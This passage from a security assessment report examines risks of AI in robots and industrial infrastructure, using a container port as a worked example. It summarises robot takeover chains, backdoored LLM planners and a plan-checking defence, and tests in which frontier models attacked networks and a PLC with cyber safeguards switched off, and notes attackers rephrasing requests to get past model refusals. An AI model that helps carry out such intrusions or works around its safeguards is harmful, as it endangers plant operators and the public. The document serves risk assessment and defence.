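An attacker doesn't need to target the AI if he can get in through the robot's ordinary software, such as its skill library. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes how Laflamme and a fellow researcher altered a preprogrammed action stored in the phone app for the Go2 robot dog. Pressing a button on the handheld controller then ran their code with full control of the system, and the operator would have had no reason to suspect the button.

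In August 2026, Laflamme published *UniBLEed*, which describes a Bluetooth takeover of Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid robot. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains how the attack worked. The robot accepted the first set-up messages from any nearby device, without Bluetooth pairing. The next stage required that robot's key, but Unitree's cloud service would give it to any customer account without checking who owned the robot. A memory error in the Wi-Fi set-up code then gave Laflamme control of the computer that runs the robot's movement. No step required deceiving a model, so better safety training would not have prevented the takeover.

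Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026, before the write-up appeared. Since then, the route through the cloud has required an account linked to the target robot, unless the attacker already has the key. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), the vulnerability record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, however, describes the attack as needing no credentials. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Laflamme reports that firmware released on 1 September blocks the chain, though he hasn't checked the fix himself. He also showed that one robot could infect another, but he tested this on only two robots in one room, and the demonstration no longer works after the cloud fix.

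The G1 EDU had another flaw, which an attacker on the same network could reach partly through the robot's chat service. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) traces it to weak file handling when the service accepts uploads. The AI feature gave the attacker an extra way in, but weak file handling is a long-known type of software flaw.

Unitree had faced much the same problem a year earlier, when IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reported a Bluetooth flaw that could spread from robot to robot. It affected two robot dogs and two humanoids because all four models shared firmware, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025). Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that a hijacked G1 could be used for covert surveillance and further cyberattacks. In October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another critical flaw in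 the Go2, rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity, with no known use by attackers.

Robots from other manufacturers have similar weaknesses. Armed forces and security teams use Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a robot dog that could plausibly patrol a port's fence. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026), the robot's control link has no cryptographic protection, so an attacker on the local network can disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control. INCIBE reported no fix.

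Cloud services can let a flaw in one machine affect a whole fleet. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a researcher who extracted a digital certificate from one Shark robot vacuum and used it to control another that he owned. He could have used the same certificate to send commands to other Shark vacuums in its cloud region until the manufacturer corrected the permissions in July 2026. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) identifies such credentials, cloud services and software update channels as likely targets. An attacker who controlled a yard vehicle manufacturer's update service could remotely alter every vehicle at the port.

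On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community launched a database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Its first analysis found that attackers could exploit 897 of 1,134 assessed flaws (79.1%) over a network or from nearby. Attackers could exploit 167 of the 255 flaws specific to robots (65.5%) without a login or any action by a user. The group could confirm a fix for 127 of the 255 (49.8%), compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software.

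It also judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety, though this figure is not a count of injuries or attacks. VicOne helped build the database, and its researchers run the related Robotic Hacking Village, so the company has a commercial interest in the subject. The database also reflects which robots researchers have examined, so cheap ones that a hacker can buy and take apart at home, such as the Go2, will probably appear in it more often than container vehicles.

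### How a fault crosses the layers

Feng and colleagues divide an embodied AI system into four layers. The physical layer contains the sensors and motors. The system layer above it contains the operating system, drivers and communication software. The decision layer contains perception, planning and control, including any language model or VLA. At the top, the cloud and data layer handles training, updates and links to the rest of the fleet.

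The layers make it easier to see which attacks a given safeguard could detect. Laflamme's G1 takeover depended on a missing check in the cloud, then continued through the Wi-Fi software in the system layer to the motors. It did not need the decision layer, where most AI safety measures work. The Binghamton backdoor starts with training data at the top and passes through the decision layer as a plan. VicOne's flyer attack starts at the bottom, where the robot's camera captures an image that the model in the decision layer turns into a motor command.

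Faults can take the same routes as attacks. Feng and colleagues observe that a stray reflection and an attacker's laser can cause the same error in a LiDAR, and the software that uses the LiDAR's output receives the same bad data either way. They therefore recommend assessing safety and cybersecurity together.

Li and colleagues arrange their own survey by capability, from perception through reasoning and planning to agentic systems that have memory and can use tools. This draws attention to a danger that is easy to miss in a diagram of components. An attacker who corrupts a robot's stored memories can cause unsafe behaviour that recurs long after the original input has gone. But their summary of threats has no entry for a flaw in Wi-Fi set-up code, so an assessor who worked only from that summary would probably miss the G1 takeover.

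### Checking the plan

One defence is to check the plan before the robot carries it out. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses another language model to judge the plan. Its team overlaps with MuTRAP's and designed it with backdoors like MuTRAP's in mind.

Harmful actions can be hard to spot when each one looks innocent on its own. For example, a robot might pour bleach into a cup, carry the cup to a table and later use it to serve coffee, with many unrelated actions in between. PROTEA removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room, then checks the actions one at a time. The judge decides whether each action is malicious, and a second call to the model updates the record of where every object is and what it contains. When the robot pours the coffee into the cup, the record should show that the cup contains bleach.

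To test this, the team inserted 91 hand-written harmful behaviours into ordinary household plans. They compared PROTEA with a simple method that gives the judge the whole plan at once. The table gives the results for the three judges that did best with the simple method.

| Judge | Harmful plans missed, whole plan | Harmful plans missed, PROTEA | False alarms as a share of all alarms, whole plan | False alarms as a share of all alarms, PROTEA |
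|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 19.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.5% | 14.4% | 3.7% | 24.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 4.5% | 5.4% | 7.1% | 31.1% |

For these judges, PROTEA caught almost no extra harmful plans and raised many more false alarms. When they checked one action at a time, they flagged harmless steps such as walking towards a bin. PROTEA did help three weaker judges, which had missed 21% to 49% of harmful plans with the simple method. All six judges are old models, and current ones would probably miss fewer harmful plans.

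False alarms would matter more at a real site, where almost every plan is harmless. If half of the test plans were harmful, Grok-3-mini wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones with the simple method and 43% with PROTEA. If those rates held for yard plans, a port with 2,000 harmless plans a day would get about 150 false alarms with the simple method and 850 with PROTEA. Dispatchers would soon start approving flagged plans without reading them.

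Altaweel and colleagues assume that the judge is trustworthy and that the description of the surroundings is correct. An attacker could break these assumptions by tampering with the judge's training or hiding a person from the sensors. A plan checker also has no plan to check when a VLA produces the movement directly or an intruder sends commands straight to the motors. The team's demonstration on a real robot showed it following a harmful plan and throwing away a container of medicine, but did not show PROTEA preventing such harm. Because people wrote the harmful behaviours by hand, the results also don't measure how well PROTEA would stop MuTRAP's poisoned planners.

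An older alternative is to write explicit rules, such as "never enter a lane while a worker is in it". Altaweel and colleagues object that experts must define such rules carefully and that the rules rarely transfer to new settings. This objection is weaker for a container yard than for a household robot, because the yard has a fixed map and a short list of permitted actions. For the port, a few dozen rules would probably be more dependable than a second language model.

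### Limiting speed and force

Limits on movement don't depend on why the machine is moving, so they can restrain a jailbroken planner, a misled VLA and a faulty one alike. For a yard vehicle, the basic rule is that it must be able to stop within the clear distance ahead:

d − vt − v²/(2a) ≥ 0

Here d is the distance to the nearest obstacle, v the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking deceleration. The controller rejects any command that would make the left-hand side negative. Engineers call such a function a control barrier function, although full versions also limit how fast its value may fall. If a vehicle has a reaction time of half a second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it may travel at no more than about 26 km/h when a person is 12 metres ahead.

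The rule depends on an accurate value for d. If a false reading puts the person 20 metres away, the speed limit rises to about 34 km/h. A vehicle that braked at the last permitted moment would still be moving at about 25 km/h when it reached them.

The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 sets out how much force, pressure and energy the human body can tolerate from robots that work beside people. Force limits alone don't account for what the robot is holding. A push of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, is harmless when a padded gripper spreads it over a few square centimetres. The same push through one square millimetre of a blade produces a pressure of 10 megapascals, a hundred times what it would produce over one square centimetre. The Binghamton arm could have stayed below a reasonable force limit and still cut a real hand. Limits on speed and force also wouldn't prevent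 a robot from serving bleach in a coffee cup.

### Separate safety controllers

A limit is also of little use if the attacker can change it. Laflamme's attack gave him control of the computer that runs the G1's movement, so he could have changed any software limits on that computer. Critical limits therefore belong in a separate controller that the main computer can't reprogram, with its own sensors and connection to the brakes. Feng and colleagues likewise argue for hardware safeguards that can block unsafe commands while the robot is moving, and suggest measuring how quickly those safeguards respond.

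A wireless emergency stop doesn't provide this independence. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the Vision 60 accepted the emergency stop command without a login, so an intruder could halt the robot. An operator who had lost the connection could not rely on that command to stop it.

Even a well-isolated controller protects only against dangers that its sensors can detect and its designers anticipated. At the port, a contact bumper wired directly to the brakes would work regardless of any fault or attack affecting the language model or the radio link, but because it acts only on contact, it protects a worker only if the vehicle is moving slowly. A scanner that triggers the brakes earlier allows higher speeds but gives an attacker another sensor to spoof. Neither device would detect that a vehicle was delivering a container of flammable liquid to the wrong place.

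## What new risks does AI bring into power, water and other infrastructure?

Owners of power stations and waterworks are adding AI to existing networks of sensors, controllers and safety systems. The harm it can do depends largely on where it is in the network. Engineers describe that position with the Purdue model, which arranges an industrial network in levels, from the devices that measure or act on the physical process up to the business systems.

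### Where AI sits in an industrial network

The table gives the AI uses that CISA and its partner agencies place at each level, with equivalents from the port.

| Level | Contents | Typical AI use | At the port |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models or reveal anomalies | Transformer thermometers, crane motors |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state | Substation relays, vehicle controllers |
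| 2 | Control systems and operator screens for one process | Early warning of equipment faults | Substation control screen |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site, including the historian, a database of past readings | Predicting maintenance, advising operators | Yard-wide traffic control |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office work, threat detection | Work orders, billing |

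Owners usually put a buffer network between levels 3 and 4 so that an intruder on the office network can't reach the controllers directly. AI systems tend to make connections across this boundary. The port's language model reads work orders at level 4 and sends destinations to machinery several levels below. Some new industrial devices have built-in AI that needs an internet connection. That connection can link a level 1 controller to its vendor without passing through the levels between. An assessor should therefore mark the level where an AI system runs and draw all of its connections.

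AI is also moving into the lower levels of industrial control systems. Lee (2026) writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that early adopters are putting AI into the control loop, and that some are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, which sells industrial security monitoring.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

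The guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, published with their partners on 3 December 2025 has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including how it fails and who is responsible for it at each stage of its life.
2. Consider whether AI suits the job. An established technique may be enough, and the contract should let the owner switch AI features off.
3. Establish governance and assurance. Engineers should try the system on test equipment before connecting it to the live plant.
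4. Build in oversight and failsafes, so that the plant can keep working when the AI doesn't.

The guidance also lists ten risks, of which only one, cybersecurity, is mainly about attackers. The other nine are poor data, model drift, unexplained decisions, alarm errors, regulatory compliance, dependence on AI, incompatibility with older equipment, complexity and unreliability. The list doesn't include how often each problem occurs, so an owner can't use it to decide which risk to tackle first.

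The agencies gave the warning quoted earlier, that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because AI can fabricate plausible answers and may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the reliability a safety system needs is hard to demonstrate. For a safety function that rarely has to act, the second-strictest level of IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, allows less than one failure per 1,000 demands. By the same calculation as for the port's test routes, an engineer would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. Running 3,000 simulations is easy, but making them resemble real emergencies is much harder, and each new version of the model would need its own tests.

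It is less clear how the judgement applies to advice. A language model that summarises alarms doesn't make a safety decision, but an operator who trusts a false summary may make a bad one. The agencies list false information given to decision-makers as a cause of unsafe conditions.

The worked example of an AI system meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead lists only one risk, that staff might replace equipment too early. An assessor who follows it could easily miss the more dangerous error, in which the model rates a failing generator as healthy and staff postpone the inspection.

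### How AI can cause harm without an attacker

The guidance describes these risks in general terms, so the examples below are invented.

Drift means that a model becomes less accurate because conditions no longer resemble its training data. Suppose a model that flags abnormal transformer temperatures at the port's substation was trained on data from when the yard held 200 refrigerated containers. The yard now holds 350, so the transformer runs hot every afternoon. The engineers tire of the alarms and retrain the model on recent readings. The model now treats the higher temperature as normal, the insulation ages faster than planned, and the transformer eventually fails while a crane is holding a container.

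Training data can be inadequate even when every reading is accurate. A well-run plant produces few records of dangerous events, and the agencies acknowledge that such cases are difficult to capture. A waterworks might have ten years of pump data without one burst pipe, because the operators always stopped the pump in time. A model trained on that history has no example of the minutes before a burst and may score those minutes as ordinary heavy demand. Operators who rely on the score would then leave the pump running.

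Alarm overload happens mostly because detectors check often and real faults are rare. A detector that checks a process once a minute and is wrong 1% of the time under normal conditions raises about 14 false alarms a day, or 430 a month. If a real fault occurs once a month, an operator who dismisses every alarm is right more than 99% of the time but misses the real fault. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore want owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events, not to judge a detector by its error rate alone.

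Operators' manual skills fade when an AI system does the work for them. For example, closing a large valve too quickly sends a pressure surge through the water main, which can break the pipe. An operator who closed valves every week would know the right speed by feel, but may not after five years of watching an AI system do it. They may also have lost the habit of looking for problems the AI has missed.

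Tighter coupling means one action leads to the next with less slack between them. At the port, separate dispatchers might once have scheduled the cranes, the vehicle chargers and the refrigerated containers. A single AI scheduler could use the substation's capacity more fully, but one bad forecast could start all three loads at once. The overload would trip a breaker and stop all three before a dispatcher could notice that the plan looked odd.

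### How an attacker could use the same weaknesses

AI projects often gather readings, network diagrams and control logic from across a plant into one store. CISA and its partners warn that an attacker could use such a store to plan a more targeted physical effect. Diagrams and safety documents remain useful to an attacker for years, and a model may retain traces of readings that the plant would otherwise have discarded. The hidden change to the pipe meters described earlier depended on knowing the system's layout, which such a store contains.

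According to Lee, several groups linked to governments or criminals have begun stealing configuration files and alarm data to learn how industrial processes work. One group, KAMACITE, spent months mapping control loops across US infrastructure. Lee doesn't connect these thefts to AI data stores, but they show that attackers want this kind of material.

Attackers often enter industrial systems through vendors' remote access. In a 2025 survey by SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, half of the industrial incidents began with unauthorised external access, often through third-party remote maintenance (Channel Post MEA, *21.5% of Organizations Experienced an ICS/OT Cyber Incident in Past Year*). Fewer than 15% of organisations had advanced controls on remote access. An AI supplier that tunes a model remotely adds another such connection.

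The agencies advise owners to keep updating their models with new plant data, which counters drift. But regular retraining also helps an attacker who can alter readings, because small changes to the readings can gradually widen the range that the model classifies as normal. An owner can reduce this danger by testing every retrained model on a fixed set of known faults and rejecting any version that misses more of them than the previous one.

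An attacker could also trigger false alarms until operators stopped investigating them, or disable the AI at a plant whose staff can't manage without it. Neither attack would require access to the model's internals. The next section covers whether AI makes it easier to attack the controllers themselves.

### Can AI detect an attack on a plant?

Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure*, tested four detectors at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Their data came from a test loop that circulates molten sodium, as some reactors do, but contains no nuclear fuel. They used a month of data from 214 sensors and control settings to represent normal operation, then altered copies of recorded data to imitate 15 kinds of attack at five strengths each.

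| Detector | What it looks for | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Change point detection | Sudden changes in a sensor's statistics | 0.785 |
| LSTM network | Readings that differ from a neural network's prediction | 0.636 |
| Dependency analysis | Sensors that no longer move together as usual | 0.621 |
| Autoencoder | Readings that a neural network can't compress and rebuild accurately | 0.580 |

AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen moment during an attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal moment, so it is not a detection rate. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

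A result of 0.785 would roughly mean that a detector set to flag 1% of normal moments would flag about 11% of the moments in an attack, if both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width. The Argonne data have one moment every 30 seconds, so operators would see about 29 false flags a day. An hour-long attack would produce around 14 flags, compared with about one in a normal hour. A rule that waited for a cluster of flags might therefore catch the attack, but it would do so later, and maintenance work could also produce clusters.

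The hardest attack to detect, with an average AUC of 0.592, rounded the readings and added random noise. *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025), a longer report on the same project, explains why this attack defeated change point detection. Rounding a reading from 23.47291°C to 23.5°C removes the small fluctuations found in real sensor readings. The altered data therefore appeared to vary less than the real data, and the detector sometimes rated normal operation as more anomalous than the attack.

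The two accounts don't fully agree. The longer report lists 12 attack types and 243 runs, while the paper lists 15 and 300, yet both give the same detector averages to three decimal places. The paper also describes coordinated attacks on several sites as the easiest to detect, at 0.739, but gives a higher score, 0.903, to an attack that broke the expected physical relationships between sensors. The individual scores are therefore less reliable than the broader finding that no detector worked well against every attack.

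Because the team altered recordings, the plant couldn't respond to the attacks as a real one would. The tests also left out the safety systems, and the team did all the analysis offline. Blakely and colleagues add that maintenance and changes to settings can look like attacks unless someone gives the detector information about them.

The team also examined PRO-AID, a diagnostic program that applies checks like the one on the pipe meters to mass, momentum and energy. Unlike a suspicion score alone, it shows engineers which equation the readings violate, so they know where to start looking. But a real leak can violate the same equation as a forged reading, so someone may still have to inspect the pipe.

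Many plants can't use any of these detectors yet because they don't record the data the detectors require. Dragos estimates that fewer than 10% of industrial networks worldwide have network monitoring, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*. In 2025, 30% of Dragos's incident investigations began with a hunch that something was wrong, and usually nobody had recorded the data that could have confirmed an attack.

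### Human approval, independent safety systems and one-way data

When AI only makes recommendations, CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest putting those recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes. AI that controls equipment directly needs more care because a problem can escalate before an operator notices. For these systems, engineers should define when a person steps in, such as when a temperature passes a set limit or the AI's output conflicts with a separate sensor. Approval adds little if the approver sees only what the AI produced. The agencies recommend training staff to check AI outputs against voltage readings, vibration or their own senses.

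No human can approve an action within the 4-millisecond cycle of a protective relay, so hazards this fast need an independent safety system, as the yard vehicles do. At the substation, this could be a relay with fixed logic and its own thermometer that disconnects an overheating transformer whatever the AI recommends. The agencies also want owners to set thresholds for switching from the AI back to conventional automation.

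One-way data flow keeps an AI system from becoming a route into the plant. The control network sends copies of its readings to a staging area, and the AI works on those copies with no connection back to the control network. Some sites enforce this with a data diode, a link with a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other. An intruder who takes over the AI can't send commands through that link but can still steal the copied data or give the operators false advice.

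This arrangement works for a model that predicts when transformers will need maintenance, but not for the port's yard model, which has to send destinations to the vehicles. The port needs a return channel that accepts only a short list of commands, such as "take container 12 to bay 7".

### Running the plant by hand

When automation has to be switched off, staff must run the process manually, and few organisations are confident that they could do so for long. In the SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026), which covers industrial control systems (ICS), only 15% of the 696 people surveyed said they were fully capable of sustaining safe production of critical processes in manual mode for more than 48 hours without the central control system. Another 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% didn't know, as Zorz (2026) reports in *CISOs say OT will survive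 a cyberattack*.

These are the respondents' own judgements, not results from drills. Seven vendors sponsored the survey, according to *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026). The 40% may be the more useful figure, because an organisation that doesn't know the answer probably hasn't tried. In SANS Institute's 2023 survey, 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for reduced or manual operation. That question was easier to answer yes to, since an organisation can have a plan that wouldn't keep a plant running for two days.

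Two days is also short compared with real outages. Hinton reports that 31% of the ransomware incidents in the 2026 survey kept a facility or system down for 8 to 30 days, and 11% for one to three months.

Senior executives were more optimistic. In a separate, smaller SANS survey, every executive who answered the question expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the office network. The question was different, so the two sets of answers aren't directly comparable. Despite their optimism, the executives said that only 58% of their incident exercises required attendance by the plant managers and frontline staff who would have to operate the valves by hand.

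AI could make the shortage of manual skill worse. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 33% of organisations are using AI or automation to cover possible staff shortages. At 68% of organisations, losing one or two key people would delay or seriously endanger the response to an incident. If AI takes over these people's work when they retire, the plant may lose the knowledge it would need when the AI fails. SANS recommends testing the fallback at least once a year with the operators who would run it.

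Such a test might show that part of the port's fallback doesn't exist. Its driverless vehicles may have no seat or steering wheel, so manual operation would mean hiring ordinary tractors and drivers. The drivers would also need to know where each container is. If the only record is in the yard system, the port should print a copy every shift.

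## How much does AI help people attack industrial systems?

To estimate how likely an attack is, an assessor has to judge how much skill, time and money it would take. Assessors could once assume that few hackers were able to attack the controllers in the port's substation, because most lacked the specialist knowledge required. AI undermines that assumption if it can supply the knowledge or do a specialist's work quickly and cheaply. This section covers attackers who are people using AI as a tool, and the next covers AI agents that act against their operators' wishes.

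### What real attackers have done with AI

In August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were searching the internet for poorly protected Siemens S7 controllers, a family of PLCs found in factories, power plants and waterworks. According to *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026), the attackers access the controllers with AI-generated scripts that are disguised as monitoring software and exploit known flaws and default passwords. The targeted models include Siemens' safety controllers.

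The agencies say AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time needed to write such tools, but they don't put a number on either. They think the attackers are probably still exploring and preparing for later disruption. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* likewise describes mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. The advisory is therefore good evidence that attackers find AI useful, but weak evidence about how much damage it helps them do. Owners can close most of the openings it describes by taking controllers off the internet, installing updates and setting passwords.

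*Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another case, an intrusion in Mexico that Dragos reported in May. The attacker used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to map the networks of several government organisations, and the AI identified a water-sector management interface as a possible way into OT. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. The AI reduced the time and expertise needed to find the target and plan an approach, but it invented no new exploit.

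Attackers can already cause physical damage by simple means. Pogorelec reports that over six months attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing pressure loss and flooding, and shut down a UK gas-turbine plant for four days. The security company Forescout says recent attacks on US water controllers needed no sophisticated exploit because the controllers were exposed. AI therefore makes attacks on exposed controllers easier, but they were already easy without it.

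### Four tests, from planning to movement

Tests can show how far AI gets along an attack path, but the four main tests from autumn 2026 cover different parts of it. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that the cybersecurity company Frenos tested planning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Forescout tried to take over a single controller, and the consulting firm Booz Allen built a small imitation factory.

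| Test | What it measured | Help the AI received | Defences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frenos | Planning | Information about the targets | None, because the models only planned | Three of ten models succeeded in about 90% of attempts |
| Zero Energy | Access to a company network | Unintended internal access at the start; safeguards off | Automated controls, no security team | Two of three models succeeded in every completed run |
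| Forescout | Control of one PLC | A working exploit for a similar PLC, and an expert | None beyond the device itself | Success, then a permanently disabled PLC |
| Booz Allen | Network access and physical effect | The boundaries of the network's segments | Firewalls, segmentation and endpoint tools | All eight objectives met |

In Frenos's tests, AI models made 2,520 attempts to assemble a complete attack plan. Three that the researchers considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts, so an advanced model isn't necessarily good at this task. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, the best non-American one succeeded 36.2% of the time and the best American one 5.2%. Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't tell which products the figures describe.

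An attacker can also generate several plans without anybody noticing. If attempts were independent, five attempts with a 36.2% success rate would give about an 89% chance of at least one good plan. But a model may fail repeatedly on the same target for the same reason. The attacker must also recognise the good plan, which takes some of the knowledge the AI was supposed to supply. However, Frenos used a relatively simple setup, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks better supporting tools could have improved the results.

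**Network access.** Despite its name, Zero Energy doesn't appear to contain industrial equipment. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes it as the IT network of a fictional company doing commercial research, and the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls it an "enterprise network". At the port, succeeding on this test would be like taking over the office network. The attacker would still have to cross into the control network and do something harmful there.

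The result is still impressive. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the designers had not planted a route for the models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of about $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With only 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could be as low as 78% at 95% confidence, but that would still be ample for an attacker.

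A configuration error gave the models initial access to some internal systems, though not login credentials. The test is therefore better evidence of how well they can move through a network than of how well they can break into one. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests when the company tested attempts to bypass its safeguards. An attacker using the public version would therefore meet many refusals, but could rephrase a request or switch to an open-weight model.

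Nobody was monitoring the Zero Energy network, which may have helped the model a good deal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evasion, against 51% for the older model. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", whereas AISI regards Zero Energy, which the same model beat, as a hardened target. The two testers presumably set different standards for "hardened", so an assessor shouldn't assume the word means the same thing in both reports.

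AISI has a separate industrial range called Cooling Tower, which simulates a seven-step attack. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The same version completed a corporate network attack in 6 of 10, but ten attempts at each are too few to show that the industrial attack was harder. Spending more on computing power also helps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that each tenfold increase in computing power added about the same amount of progress, with no plateau observed.

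Forescout's researchers already had a working exploit for one WAGO controller and wanted to adapt it to a similar one. They gave Claude the exploit, the second controller and its firmware. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model usage. That excludes the time of the researcher, who repeatedly steered Claude away from dead ends. Once the exploit worked, Claude produced two harmless demonstrations of control within 12 minutes. When the team asked for something more ambitious, Claude wrote to the wrong part of the controller's memory and permanently disabled the device.

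Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI, and kept the device working. But Forescout used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which are no longer the best models available. Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* (2026) reports that in Forescout's yearly tests on ordinary software, 93% of models failed to develop an exploit in 2025, while half of the 2026 models produced a simple one without help. Forescout expects AI to make similar progress on embedded devices, but more slowly.

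**Physical effect.** Booz Allen's isolated testbed came closest to a real plant, with hundreds of devices, real controllers and a robotic arm. The models received no engineering documents or guidance on operational technology. In one run, a model got through the outer defences and started operating in the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, a model found the arm, took administrative control of it and moved it. A person had to approve any physical action, so the movement was not fully autonomous.

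The figure of eight out of eight counts the objectives reached, not the share of runs that succeeded. The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own communication methods, as a skilled engineer could have done. They saved time by combining research, exploit-writing and troubleshooting that would otherwise have taken several specialists days. The security tools slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but Pogorelec mentions no human team responding to the alerts. In one run, a local setting on the equipment blocked a remote motor start. The port could add similar protection cheaply, for example with a key switch on each crane that an operator must turn before the motor accepts remote commands.

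### Who ran the tests

Three of the four testers sell security products or services, and alarming results help them sell. Booz Allen's earlier report on AI attackers, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), called for binding readiness deadlines for infrastructure operators. Alongside the report, the company launched a product that lures attackers' AI towards decoys, according to ExecutiveBiz. Dragos' *Frontier AI in OT Defense*, which advertises a talk by the company's chief executive, describes the Mexican case as an "intrusion into a Mexican water utility", which a reader could easily take to mean that the attacker reached the pumps.

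A commercial interest can influence which test a company builds and which runs it publicises, though it doesn't make a measurement wrong. Forescout's account is somewhat more credible because it includes the dead ends, the broken controller and the admission that AI may have wasted an expert's time.

### Does specialist knowledge still protect a plant?

The evidence could mean that the need for expertise no longer protects industrial systems. Experts interviewed by Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, say the expertise and effort an attack requires now deter attackers much less than they used to. Booz Allen's models found what they needed on the network without any guidance on operational technology (OT). Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined real misuse of AI and question whether technical sophistication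 is still a good measure of how dangerous an attacker is. If they are right, a threat model that sorts attackers by skill into "amateur", "criminal" and "government" will underestimate the danger from the first two.

The opposing view is that entering a control network is the easier part of an attack. To cause a particular physical result, an attacker has to understand the industrial process, and none of the four tests measured that understanding. Moving a robotic arm is much simpler than overheating a transformer while its protective relay stays closed, which would require knowing the transformer's thermal limits, its load and the relay's settings. Frenos gave its models information about the targets that a real attacker would have to collect first. Forescout's broken controller also shows that a mistake can easily end an attack that needs the equipment to keep working.

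The equipment's fragility doesn't protect it against an attacker who only wants an outage, though. Sabin notes that even a failed attack can disrupt an industrial system, because the equipment may react badly to unexpected traffic. A disabled controller ruined Forescout's experiment, but an extortionist attacking the port's substation might want that result.

Each reading therefore seems correct for a different kind of harm. Crude disruption, such as cutting power to the cranes, probably no longer requires an industrial specialist if the attacker can reach the controllers. Precise or concealed damage probably still requires one, unless the attacker steals the plant's diagrams and settings. The data stores that AI projects create are an obvious place to look for these.

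### Revising and dating the assumptions

A single score for attacker capability hides this difference. The port could record its assumptions separately, each with a basis and an event that would trigger a review:

| Assumption, December 2026 | Basis | Review if |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker with little OT experience can find and access an exposed PLC | Siemens advisory | The port changes its remote access |
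| An intruder can get from the perimeter to the control zone in about 16 minutes | One Booz Allen run | A test with active defenders gives another figure |
| Secretly overloading the transformer still takes a power engineer | No test has measured this | A test or incident shows AI causing a chosen physical effect |

The last entry is the weakest because it rests on missing evidence, so the assessor should mark it as a guess.

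Threat models need to revise their estimates of how often attackers will try, as well as how skilled they are. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, predicts that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency more than it changes their goals. Suppose attackers make five attempts a year on the port's control network, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is about 5%. If AI makes attempts easy enough that attackers make fifty a year, it rises to about 40%, with no increase in skill. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which they aren't if they all rely on the same exposed controller, because disconnecting it would defeat them all.

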